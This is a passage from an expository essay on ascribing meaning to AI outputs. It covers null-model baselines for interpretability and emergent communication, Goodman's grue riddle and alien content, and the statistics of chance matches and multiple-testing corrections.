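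Structure in the input can survive a layer with random weights. Let z be a long list of numbers representing the concepts in a passage, nearly all of them zero, and let a matrix D pack this list into a shorter one, x = Dz. A layer with random weights W turns x into Wx = (WD)z. This is the same sparse list z, packed by WD instead of D, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover it. This algebra leaves out some steps in real layers. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks may make their inputs sparser, but they left open which effect explains the results for language models.

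### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Comparing against a language model with random weights tests what training added to the language model, but not what the autoencoder adds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language models trained and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction. The direction is the pattern of activity that the feature adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the language model's activations. One baseline fixed the directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder's weights at random values. A third let the directions change during training but kept them close to their random starting points.

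| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rebuilt activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Match between single features and known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Success of targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row shows that edits worked about as well when part of the autoencoder had stayed close to random values. This is awkward for anyone who, like Chalmers, looks to interventions for stronger evidence, because it means a successful edit is not enough to show that the autoencoder has found the network's own features.

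However, the third baseline is less random than it sounds, because its autoencoders could still learn a good deal. Their directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction can meet this condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

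Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, with each data point a list of 100 numbers. When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the data, but one of those recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the fourth design recovered 43% and the other three 7–9%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild its input fairly well from features that are mostly not the true ones, although a better design reduces the problem.

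### A link between messages and actions without communication

Researchers had met similar problems earlier in work on communicating agents. In the games Lowe and colleagues used, each agent chose from two, four or eight actions, and a table that changed at random each round set the reward for every combination of choices. The team measured how well an agent's messages predicted its own next action by computing the mutual information between the two, which they called speaker consistency. Speaker consistency was well above the level for random messages.

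To test whether this link came from communication, the team trained other agents but replaced each message with a randomly chosen one before it reached the partner. The messages an agent sent could not affect its partner or the rewards, yet they predicted the agent's own actions just as well.

| How the agents were built and trained | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages delivered | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
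| Messages replaced at random | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The link between messages and actions arose because each agent used one network to produce both. To choose actions well, the network had to place situations that called for the same action close together in its last shared layer. The messages also came from this layer, so even an output with random weights tended to give similar messages before similar actions. When the team used separate networks, they judged that the link disappeared, though about a quarter of it remained in the games with four actions.

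Even when messages arrived, changing them made practically no difference to the receiver's choice in 89% of games with two actions, 98% with four and 99.9% with eight. The receivers had little need of the messages, because a probe could predict the other agent's action about as well from the rewards alone.

A null model that kept the design of the agents but removed the communication exposed this error. More trials would not have exposed it, because the correlation was real and a larger sample would have made it look more certain. Lowe and colleagues do not claim that the problem is common, but they suspect that it can arise wherever an agent's messages and actions share layers.

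### Purity scores against shuffled messages

The simplest null model for a score computed from a table of inputs and outputs is shuffled data, as in a permutation test. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) used shuffling to check purity, the measure Lazaridou and colleagues used for their guessing game. The senders used four-symbol messages to describe pictures of single objects, which came in eight shapes and seven colours. The receiver had to pick the target from 41 pictures in a discrimination game, and produce the picture from the message alone in a reconstruction game.

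The baseline shuffled the pictures among the messages but kept the number of pictures per message the same. The results are averages over five pairs of agents, with standard deviations of two to five percentage points.

| Game | Colour purity, trained | Colour purity, shuffled | Shape purity, trained | Shape purity, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 54% | 49% | 49% | 48% |
| Discrimination | 49% | 43% | 42% | 42% |

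A purity of 54% is less impressive than it looks, because chance purity here is well above the 14% that seven colours might suggest. The agents used between 250 and 310 different messages, on average, for 896 test pictures, so a typical message covered only about three. In any group of three pictures, the most common colour accounts for at least a third. If the colours are random and equally common, all three pictures match in 1 of 49 cases, exactly two match in 18, and none match in 30. The average purity is then (1 × 1 + 18 × 2/3 + 30 × 1/3) / 49, or about 47%. This is close to the shuffled scores, and the trained agents hardly improved on it. Lazaridou and colleagues reported a much larger margin over chance.

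The messages carried information about the pictures despite their low purity. Ben Zion and colleagues also measured how much pictures with the same message differed from each other, using the network that encoded the pictures for the sender. This variation was about 48% lower than the shuffled baseline in the reconstruction game and 18% lower in the discrimination game. Apparently, not much of the information concerned colour or shape. The objects also varied in position, size and rotation, so the messages may have tracked one of these. An interpreter who tested only colour and shape could easily have concluded that the messages were arbitrary.

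The team also proved that a discrimination game can reward messages even when the pictures that share a message have nothing in common. If a sender uses all its messages equally often, some receiver can achieve the best possible result with it, however arbitrarily the sender assigns messages to pictures. That receiver uses the full assignment to choose the candidate that matches the message. With two candidates and ten messages, the wrong picture shares the target's message in one round out of ten, and the receiver then has to pick at random. It is therefore right 95% of the time overall, and this success depends entirely on the messages.

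This is a reason for caution about the guessing game of Lazaridou and colleagues, where the receiver also needed the symbol to find the target. A message can affect the receiver without standing for any category an interpreter could name. The proof allows receivers to learn any assignment, which real networks cannot do. The trained agents in the discrimination game did group similar pictures to some extent, but on handwritten digits their messages matched the digits much less closely than messages from the reconstruction game, which matched them almost perfectly.

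### Which claim each null model tests

These null models keep different things the same, so beating them supports different claims.

| Null model | What stays the same | What a higher score for the real system supports |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs, assigned to inputs at random | How often each output occurs | The outputs correlate with the category |
| Network with random weights | The network's design and the inputs | Training strengthened the correlation |
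| Random layers after trained embeddings | The design, the inputs and the embeddings | The later layers strengthened it |
| Autoencoder with random parts | The trained network | The autoencoder's learned features improve on random ones |
| Agents that receive random messages | The game and the agents' design | Communication contributes to the link |

None of these comparisons tests meaning directly. Showing that a receiver uses a message also requires an intervention like the one Lowe and colleagues made.

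Sceptics sometimes go too far in calling a match in a random network an artefact, because the description of the feature can still be true. One feature in an untrained Pythia model, for example, did respond to the word "papers". Heap and colleagues accept that an autoencoder may accurately describe the simple computation that a random network performs. Their results count against the claim that training taught the network a concept, but not against every description of what a feature responds to.

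There is still a good reason to deny that the feature in the untrained model means "papers". On Harding's criteria, the feature carries information, but nothing uses it, and it cannot misrepresent because no task sets a standard by which its activity could be a mistake. This objection concerns use, so it would apply even if the randomised network had scored much lower than the trained one.

A system can also have meaningful outputs even if it fails to beat a randomised network. Suppose a gate opens whenever the picture system returns a *vokt* string, and its builders keep the system because the gate lets most animals through. A random network's strings might match animals equally well because the network preserves differences in shape and colour. But only the working system's strings have the function of letting animals through, so opening the gate for something else would be a mistake. The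 agreement score cannot settle what the strings mean here, because it does not measure how they are used.

Beating a null model doesn't settle which interpretation is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny system whose input is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the system's behaviour, and another who switches off A finds the same about B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

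A researcher can decide between these explanations by intervening on the parts. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which the explanation based on B alone cannot predict. Doing the same to B rules out the explanation based on A alone, so only the explanation that includes both parts remains. For the picture system, the equivalent test would use new pictures on which "animal" and "thing with a rounded body" make different predictions. Comparing the original score with that of a random network would not distinguish the two interpretations.

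The choice of null model can also be abused. An interpreter who wants a positive result can stop at shuffling, and a sceptic can choose a null model that already has the meaning in question. The paper lists partially trained networks among the possible null models, and such a network may already have learned to signal "animal". Anyone who uses one has to argue that it has not, which requires some idea of what it takes for a string to mean "animal". The paper recommends that researchers report which null model they chose, though its framework is optional for work meant only to generate hypotheses. It also notes that several of these comparisons need no more computation than a single pass through the network, so the computation required is rarely a good reason to omit them.

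The two claims about DALL-E 2's hidden vocabulary would need different null models. One could test whether "Apoploe vesrreaitais" is unusual as a prompt by entering many arbitrary strings and counting how often each produces a consistent subject. One could test whether the farmers' subtitles were about birds or vegetables by comparing them with gibberish from pictures of unrelated scenes. If strings from pictures of farmers produced birds and vegetables no more often than strings from pictures of, say, dentists, there would be no reason to think the farmers were talking about either.

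## The case that odd categories may be the system's own

Both views so far treat a category such as "animals or teapots" as a warning sign. On the third view, the system may really sort pictures that way, and the category may look odd only because of the language the interpreter uses to describe it. The best-known argument that oddness depends on language is a puzzle about emeralds.

### Grue, bleen and entrenchment

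The philosopher Nelson Goodman presented the puzzle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, a book from the mid-1950s. His definitions can be stated using a future time t. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. A thing is bleen if it is blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t. Neither definition requires anything to change colour at t.

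| Colour | Does anyone examine it before t? | New word |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Yes | Grue |
| Blue | No | Grue |
| Blue | Yes | Bleen |
| Green | No | Bleen |

All the emeralds examined so far were green, so they were all grue as well. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But if all emeralds are grue, any emerald first examined after t will be blue. Everyone expects it to be green, and Goodman asked what justifies that expectation.

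Whether green or grue is the simpler category depends on which words one starts with. Defined in terms of green and blue, grue is a disjunctive category with a date built in. But a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green as "grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t", which makes green the disjunctive category with a date in it. Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, points out that the riddle depends on this perfect symmetry, since it makes any evidence for the ordinary prediction equally good evidence for the strange one. He thinks that this dependence defeats what was supposed to be new in the riddle.

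The description "animals or teapots" can be turned around in a similar way. Suppose a language had a word, "anipot", for anything that is an animal or a teapot. In the invented example with 120 pictures, its speakers would describe what we call manufactured objects as "teapots or things that are not anipots". Real languages also differ like this. Latin had one word for a father's brother and another for a mother's brother, so a Roman might have seen the English "uncle" as a disjunctive category.

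Goodman's own answer, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, was entrenchment, which is the record of a category's use in past predictions. People have long used "green" in predictions and have never used "grue", so on this account they should go on using "green". Goodman (1984) later stressed that a category is right because people have adopted it in their reasoning, not the other way round. An early critique, *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965), offers counterexamples to the theory as a whole and to particular parts of it. Collier, in *Formalism, Foundations, and Forecast*, reads Goodman's answer as a turn towards conventionalism, which makes standards of good reasoning depend partly on the practices people happen to share.

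An interpreter who applied this rule to an opaque system would prefer "animal" to "anipot" before running any trials, because people have a long record of predictions about animals and none about anipots. That human record is a reasonable guide to what people should expect of emeralds, but a poor guide to how a system sorts pictures if training gave the system different habits. Goodman did allow for change, describing entrenchment as "resulting from inertia modified by invention". People could adopt a system's category and build up a record with it.

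### Whether a category can be gerrymandered in every language

It is hard to identify bad categories by their complexity without reference to anyone's language. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) explains that any theory, however complicated, can be written as "Ξ = 0" by introducing a symbol Ξ that packs all its hypotheses together. Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a description by the length of the shortest program that produces it, does not solve the problem, because one has to choose a language before calculating it, and any given theory is trivially short in some language.

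Scorzato thinks that measurement gives a reason to prefer green to grue. He proposes that a single direct measurement always gives a value with one unbroken range of error. A thermometer can show 20 °C give or take a degree, but it cannot show "either about 20 °C or about 30 °C". Suppose someone measures the colour of a newly found emerald at a time very close to t. The result is a single range when described as green or blue, but it splits in two when described as grue or bleen, because no clock is accurate enough to show for certain whether the examination came before or after t. Even long after t, nobody holding a green emerald could say whether it was grue or bleen without knowing when it was first examined. Measuring grue therefore takes more than an instrument for colour, which makes a theory about grue more complex.

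If Scorzato is right, green is simpler than grue in any language, but the comparison still depends on what one can measure. Scorzato holds that the nature of the problem determines what that is. This is less clear for an opaque AI system, because the system and its interpreter receive different inputs. An image system might receive a brightness value for each point in an image, and it measures neither "animal" nor "anipot" directly. David Lewis's idea that some properties are natural in themselves would avoid the difficulty, but only if an interpreter could find out which properties are natural.

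"Gerrymandered" and "disjunctive" mean different things, and part of the confusion comes from treating them as synonyms. A category is gerrymandered if someone drew its boundary to fit results already seen. That remains true when the category is translated into another language, although the translation may change whether it looks disjunctive. An electoral district may have a ragged edge because it follows a river, while a neat rectangle may have been drawn by a politician who had studied the voting figures. Similarly, an interpreter who settles on "things with rounded bodies" after looking at the table of results has gerrymandered the category just as much as one who settles on "animals or teapots", although the first sounds more natural. The third view can be used to answer the complaint that a category is strange, but not yet the complaint that the interpreter chose it after looking at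 the results.

### A factor that no human word matches

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) ask what it would be like to meet a system whose categories are not ours. They accept that many systems need familiar content. A program that examines tumours is useful to doctors only if its outputs mean "malignant" and "benign", because doctors are asking which of the two a tumour is.

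In their example of unfamiliar content, people in a town have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed a data-mining system everything they can find, including medical records, weather reports, court rulings, social media posts and traffic data. The system identifies a crucial factor and flags some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure as carriers. The factor might be a known parasite that thrives in certain weather, or a disease that nobody has noticed, in which case people only need a new name for it. But it might also be a cause that cuts across "disease", "violence" and every other category people use, so that they would struggle even to say what sort of thing they were looking for.

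In this last case, human language has no matching predicate, whether a single word or a longer description. "Animals or teapots" is not alien content by that standard, because the phrase expresses it, but it could still be a symptom of alien content. If a system sorted pictures by a category that English cannot express, an interpreter with six kinds of picture to work with would end up with a list of kinds joined by "or". The list would fit the pictures already tried fairly well but go wrong on others. The improved agreement score of 75.8% could arise this way, but it could also come from redrawing the categories around a lucky run.

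Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, compares the data-mining case to grue and considers it the least alien of the possibilities that Cappelen and Dever raise. Grue-like words would be strange predicates, perhaps too strange for people to learn in practice, but still predicates. He finds it plausible that languages with such words are possible, and natural to speculate that some human language already contains a word that would look grue-like to us. He reserves the term "alien" for differences of structure. A language might build its sentences from parts unlike names, predicates or anything else we know, or it might have no sentences that are true in some circumstances and false in others. Cappelen and Dever imagine a map-making system that keeps redesigning its own methods until its maps mix space, time and politics in ways no human reader could follow.

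This distinction makes the third view more modest, and easier to believe, when applied to the picture system. The supposed category divides pictures into two groups, as "animal" does, and only its boundary is in a strange place, so a defender of the view does not have to suppose an unfamiliar kind of language.

Eklund also warns against judging content by appearances. He imagines a language in which "mortal senile wise" is a complete sentence. It looks alien, but a simple convention could make it mean that something is mortal, senile and wise. Conversely, Cappelen and Dever note that a system's output "Lucie is high risk" might not mean what those words mean in English. So *vokt* looking like gibberish is no evidence that its content is strange.

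### Why translation may find nothing

A follower of Quine or Davidson might doubt that alien content is possible, on the grounds that radical translation always produces some translation and so leaves no content that humans cannot express. Cappelen and Dever reply that it may produce none, because an interpreter might see that a creature is sorting objects intelligently but find no human category that sorts them the same way.

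Cappelen and Dever add a reason that applies more directly to machines. Radical translation relies on the speaker's beliefs and desires, rational actions or knowledge, depending on the version. Quine's linguist, for example, assumes that the speaker has beliefs about rabbits and is willing to share them. A system may have no desires, and may have beliefs only by analogy. But Cappelen and Dever note that people build such systems to serve human desires, so an interpreter might be able to use the purposes of the people around a system in place of the desires it lacks.

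If translation fails, they see two other ways to deal with alien content. One, which they call bridging, is to look for a content of our own that corresponds to the system's without being the same. Sometimes the two are similar enough. Gottlob Frege thought that two people rarely attach exactly the same sense to a name but can communicate if their senses are close. Sometimes one content is part of the other, as when a description of a painting captures only some of what the painting shows.

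Where neither relation holds, we have to build a new bridge. Cappelen and Dever model this on the word "ouch". A person who says "ouch" expresses pain rather than reporting it, so "I am in pain" is not a translation. But a listener who treats "ouch" as if it meant "I am in pain" will understand most of what is going on. They suggest choosing the bridge by asking what function a content serves, such as helping to explain what someone goes on to do.

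With bridging, the interpreter of the picture system can use "animals or teapots" more cautiously, as the nearest available English description of *vokt*, without claiming that it is what *vokt* means. The agreement score then measures how well the description works for these six kinds of picture.

The other option is integration, in which people adopt the system's category as one of their own. Suppose the data-mining system flashes a red light whenever it detects its factor. The researchers could introduce the word "gloobish" and define it as "having the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever call this semantic deference, because reliance on the system is part of what the word means. This is easy to do, but someone who calls a bird gloobish in this sense has learned nothing about the factor.

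They want metasemantic deference, in which "gloobish" means the factor itself and reliance on the system only explains how the word came to mean that. People defer to each other this way all the time. In Hilary Putnam's well-known example, a man who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to mean elms, because he relies on people who can tell them apart.

It is uncertain whether people can defer to a machine in this way. Deferring to someone may involve respecting them and believing that they know more, and an AI system may neither merit respect nor have knowledge. Even if deference passes meanings between humans, it might not pass them from a machine to a human. Cappelen and Dever think the answer depends on what gives the system's outputs their meaning. If the meaning comes from causal interaction with other users of the system's language, people could join them by interacting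 with the system for a while. If it comes from a convention of being truthful and trusting one another, joining might be impossible, because the system may not be able to take part in conventions.

### How alien is too alien?

So far it seems that almost anything could have alien content. Cappelen and Dever address this worry with the story of Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, belongs to no community of speakers, and does nothing that an interpreter could make sense of. Alex answers that these are human ways of having meaning, and that a rock's statements get their meaning from the position of its quartz crystals.

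Alex has appealed to an alien metasemantics, an unfamiliar account of what makes something mean what it does. Cappelen and Dever think that such accounts could be true of AI systems, but that anyone who proposes one has an "explanatory debt". They compare meaning to a recession. Creatures without money or jobs could have a recession if their bartering slowed down, because a recession is a slowdown in economic activity. But it would make no sense to say that their recession consisted in all of them needing a haircut. Similarly, if content is a matter of the circumstances in which something is true, an account of meaning has to explain what connects an output with some circumstances and not others, and the crystals in a rock cannot explain that.

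When the content is very unfamiliar, Cappelen and Dever suggest asking what content is for. They imagine a system built to guide the world economy, whose outputs have probabilities over strategies in certain games as their contents. To show that these are contents, one would have to show that they make sense of judging the system by how well it guides the economy. If that approach also fails, they are willing to ask what lies behind the purposes of content, and then what lies behind that, with no limit in principle. Eklund doubts that there can be an endless chain of facts, each determining how the one below determines meaning. He prefers a single general theory of meaning that would yield the accounts for humans and machines as special cases.

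Eklund also raises a question that applies even to mild cases. He discusses an invented language whose strings of symbols someone has systematically matched with sets of possible circumstances. He says such matchings are easy to construct, but it is difficult to say what justifies treating the strings as representations at all. The same question arises about the picture system, whatever words one uses for its categories. For most of his paper, Eklund assumes that AI systems use language, but he also mentions that people may treat them as having contents only because it is convenient.

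### Rescuing a failed ascription

The most serious objection to the third view is that it could rescue any ascription from any result. Suppose the interpreter says *vokt* means "animal", but twelve teapots turn up in the *vokt* cluster. The interpreter replies that the system's category includes some teapots. Then a new horse produces a *serul* string, and the interpreter replies that the category excludes some horses. Nobody can show that either reply is wrong, because the category has no boundary apart from the results.

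In the extreme case, the category becomes a list of the 65 pictures that happened to produce *vokt* strings. The agreement score for "on the list" is 100%, but the list makes no prediction about any other picture. Semantic deference also guarantees perfect agreement. If *vokt* means "whatever the system picks out with *vokt* strings", the ascription is correct in every trial by definition, and no *vokt* string can be mistaken. Yet the possibility of error was one of Harding's criteria for representation, and it is the subject of Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem.

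Scorzato illustrates the same trick with a joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Anyone who claims to have lived there must be lying, so the theory has to say that people lie less than 1% of the time, except those who say they have lived in Bielefeld, who always lie. A believer could hide this awkward exception by inventing the term "Ξ-people" for everyone who does not claim to have lived there, and then stating simply that Ξ-people lie less than 1% of the time. Scorzato replies that if the new category is as good as the old one, the believer should use it everywhere. Surveys on every subject would then have to ask whether the respondent had lived in Bielefeld, and no such data exist.

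This suggests a way to tell whether an interpreter has discovered a category the system uses or invented one to save an interpretation. An interpreter who says that the system sorts pictures into anipots and other things should be willing to use "anipot" to predict how it will sort pictures other than those that prompted the word. If the word only serves to explain away twelve teapots, there is no reason to believe that the system uses the category.

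### Teaching the category by examples

A defender of alien content may be unable to define the category, and so may find it hard to say what the category predicts. But people can often use a category they cannot define. Cappelen and Dever suggest that we might learn an alien category from examples. If so, anyone who has learned it can apply it to new cases, and can be wrong about them.

In a hypothetical experiment, a volunteer studies the 120 pictures, each labelled with the cluster its string fell into, without any explanation of the labels. The volunteer then sorts 40 new pictures before anyone runs the system on them. Some show things missing from the first set, such as kettles, snakes and umbrellas. These pictures matter most because a volunteer who has only memorised "herons, frogs, horses and teapots" would have no basis for sorting a kettle.

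Suppose the volunteer's sorting agrees with the system on 32 of the 40 pictures. Someone tossing a coin for each picture would do at least that well about once in 11,000 attempts. But a volunteer who had only learned "animal" might also do well, so the score alone would not show that the category is unfamiliar. If the rule "animals produce *vokt* strings" gets only 22 of the same pictures right, the volunteer has picked up something that the rule misses. The interpreter should also try other familiar rules, such as "things with rounded bodies". If one of them does as well as the volunteer, the interpreter doesn't need to suppose that the content is alien.

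If the volunteer gets only 20 right, the experiment gives no support to the claim that the category exists. The defender might reply that the category is too alien for people to learn, which could be true, as Eklund's remarks about grue-like words allow. Training a second neural network in place of the volunteer would not help much, because its success would show that the strings follow some pattern in the pictures, which we already know if the system always returns the same string for the same picture.

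Goodman's riddle also applies to the volunteer, because any set of examples fits many different categories. Which one the volunteer learns depends on what people find similar. A good score therefore shows that the volunteer and the system extend the examples in the same way to the pictures tested, but they might still differ on other pictures. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that people might be unable to grasp what unites an alien category, however much they learn about which things belong to it. In that case, Cappelen and Dever would fall back on bridging and look for the most similar human category.

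The defender concedes to the sceptic that the original 120 trials cannot establish the odd category, since the interpreter drew the category from them, and that a category's strangeness is no evidence that it belongs to the system. The defender also still has to make the comparison with a null model, since a volunteer might learn to predict the strings of a network with random weights too. Success in the experiment would show that the system sorts pictures in a way that people can learn, but not that training produced this way of sorting or that anything depends on the strings. Without some account of what the strings are for, the defender has not given the kind of explanation that Alex needs to give for the rock.

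## How searching over categories and trials produces agreement by chance

An interpreter who searches for a good match will sometimes find one by luck. The probability depends on how many categories, strings and stopping points the interpreter considers, and in simple cases we can calculate it exactly. The coin-tossing and random-picture systems in this section are invented, and their figures are illustrative.

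### A system that tosses a coin

Suppose a system receives a picture, ignores it and tosses a fair coin, returning the symbol A for heads and B for tails. An interpreter who doesn't know this shows the system ten kinds of picture: herons, frogs, horses, snakes, teapots, ladders, bicycles, kites, canoes and pianos. Because the system has only two possible outputs, the interpreter doesn't need to cluster them and only has to decide where to draw the category boundaries.

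The interpreter begins with one trial per kind. Herons, frogs, ladders and kites give A, and the other six kinds give B. The category "the kinds that gave A" matches the symbol A in every trial, so the agreement score is 100%. The score would have been 100% however the coin had landed, because the interpreter used the results to define the category. The category's name makes this obvious, but a more natural-sounding name would hide it. Herons and kites fly, frogs jump and people climb ladders, so the interpreter might write that A means "thing that goes up".

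More trials make the match less perfect. Let the number of trials per kind be an odd number, r = 2m + 1, so that there are no ties, and let the interpreter assign each kind to the symbol it produced more often. To find the expected agreement score, pick any one trial and look at the other 2m trials of the same kind. If they split evenly between A and B, the chosen trial decides the majority and is certain to agree with it. If they do not split evenly, one symbol leads by at least two, so the chosen trial cannot change the majority and agrees with it half the time. The probability of an even split is

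t = C(2m, m) / 2^(2m)

where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose which m of the 2m trials gave A. The expected agreement is therefore

t × 1 + (1 − t) × 1/2 = 1/2 + t/2 = 1/2 + C(2m, m) / 2^(2m+1)

With three trials per kind, the other two split evenly half the time, which gives 1/2 + 1/4, or 75%.

| Trials per kind | Expected agreement with the fitted category | Expected agreement on fresh trials |
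|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 69% | 50% |
| 25 | 58% | 50% |
| 101 | 54% | 50% |

Fresh trials give 50% because the new coin tosses have nothing to do with the old ones, which determined the category.

More trials bring the expected score in the table closer to 50%, but no number of trials makes the false match look like chance to an interpreter who forgets about the search and compares the score with 50%. This is because the surplus over 50% and the chance variation shrink together. With 25 trials per kind, or 250 in all, agreement with a category fixed in advance would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points. A score of 58% is about 2.5 standard deviations above 50%, which gives a p-value of about 0.007. With 101 trials per kind, the expected score falls to 54%, but the standard deviation falls to 1.6 points, so the score is again about 2.5 standard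 deviations above 50%.

### How many categories there are to search

There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to put each of ten kinds on one of two sides. Two of these leave a side empty, and the other 1,022 count each split twice, so there are 511 ways to split the kinds into two categories. If a system chooses between two symbols by coin toss, with one trial per kind, and the interpreter may decide afterwards which symbol goes with which category, any particular split has a 1 in 512 chance of fitting perfectly. No two splits can both fit perfectly, so the chance that one of the 511 does is 511/512. No split fits perfectly only when the coin gives the same symbol all ten times.

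A system with more than two output clusters gives the interpreter more freedom, because the kinds of input can then be sorted into three or more categories. Three kinds can be grouped in five ways: all together, all separate, or any one apart from the other two. Ten kinds can be grouped in 115,975 ways. Twenty kinds have 524,287 two-way splits and about 52 trillion groupings in total.

Most of these splits are absurd, and nobody would propose a meaning that covered pianos, snakes and canoes but not bicycles. Considering only sensible categories reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the interpreter regards only 20 of the 511 splits as sensible, and reports a match if at least nine of the ten kinds fit. The coin meets this standard for any one split about 2.1% of the time. If the 20 splits were independent, at least one would match about 35% of the time. Interpreters can also loosen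 their idea of a sensible category once they have seen the results, as with "thing that goes up".

### Correcting for the number of tests

The 35% comes from a general formula. If n independent tests each have a false-positive rate of a, the chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

For 20 tests at the usual 5%, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the interpreter reports a match only if its p-value is at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% even if the tests overlap, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their probabilities.

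Correcting for all 511 splits of the ten kinds lowers the significance level to about 0.0001. With one trial per kind, even a perfect fit has a p-value of 1/512, or about 0.002, so no split can pass. With two trials per kind, a perfect fit has a p-value of 1/524,288 and passes. This is reasonable because coin flips would perfectly fit one of the 511 splits only about once in a thousand experiments.

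The Bonferroni correction is often stricter than it needs to be. Two splits that differ only in where they put pianos will have nearly the same score, yet it treats them as two separate chances of a false match. An interpreter who corrects for all 115,975 partitions might therefore miss a real pattern.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a milder correction in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false matches among those reported. The interpreter ranks the n p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with a limit of 0.05 × i/n. The interpreter then finds the last p-value at or below its limit, and reports that match and all those ranked before it. Suppose 20 tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012 and 0.03, with the rest above 0.05. The first five limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so the procedure reports the first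 three matches. Bonferroni would report only the first. The milder rule suits someone compiling a dictionary of many strings who can accept a few wrong entries. Its usual guarantee holds only if the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

### Choices that nobody counts

Both corrections need the number of tests, and a reader usually knows only about the tests the interpreter reported. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) shows how a few unreported choices can produce a false finding. The three psychologists randomly assigned 20 undergraduates to listen to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece. According to their birth dates, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). The data were real and the test was standard, but the psychologists had left out some of the choices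 that led to this result.

For each set of choices, they then simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect and counted how often at least one of the available analyses gave p < 0.05. The last column of the table adds a comparable choice in content ascription.

| Choice open to the researcher | False-positive rate | Comparable choice for an interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | Try two ways of scoring the match |
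| Add ten observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | Run more trials if the score is low |
| Adjust for gender, or let the effect depend on it | 11.7% | Adjust for the brightness of the pictures |
| Drop one of three conditions, or keep all three | 12.6% | Leave out an awkward category of picture |
| All four | 60.7% | |

None of these choices is wrong in itself, so people make them without feeling that they are cheating. Simmons and colleagues attribute them to ambiguity about the best analysis and the desire for a significant result. Research on language models has a similar problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes studies that try dozens of prompt formats and temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are) and then report only the one that reached significance, as if it had been planned.

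An interpreter can have the same problem after running only one test. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish running many tests and reporting the best from running one test but being ready to choose a different one if the data had been different. They think the second case is common and that researchers rarely recognise it, because they remember running only one analysis.

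One of Gelman and Loken's examples is the psychologist Daryl Bem's claim to have found extrasensory perception. In his first experiment, 100 students guessed the positions of pictures better than chance would predict, but only when the pictures were erotic. Bem replied to critics that earlier studies had led him to expect exactly this. Gelman and Loken do not doubt his account of his motives, but point out that his theory could have accommodated other results just as well. If the students had done worse than chance on erotic pictures, he could have said that arousal interfered with their powers. His theory would also have fitted a result in which men did well with erotic pictures and women with romantic ones. One scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and which of them researchers test can depend on the data.

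The same thing could happen with the coin-tossing system. Suppose the interpreter suspects from the start that it distinguishes animals from objects. If herons, frogs, horses and snakes all give A, the suspicion looks right. If snakes give B, the interpreter may decide that A means "animal with legs", and if herons give B as well, "animal with four legs". In each case the interpreter calculates one p-value and can honestly report having had the idea beforehand. But the interpreter doesn't know the right n for either correction, because it would have to include tests that were never run and that he or she may never have thought of.

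Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticise people for what they would have done with other data, because anyone who uses a p-value has already accepted this way of thinking. A p-value is a statement about data that might have occurred. They also note that the problem would matter little if real differences and samples were large and measurement errors small. If a system gave A in 24 of 25 trials for each of five kinds and in one of 25 for each of the other five, the score would be 96%, and searching through 250 coin tosses would not produce a score close to that.

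### Selecting strings that look consistent

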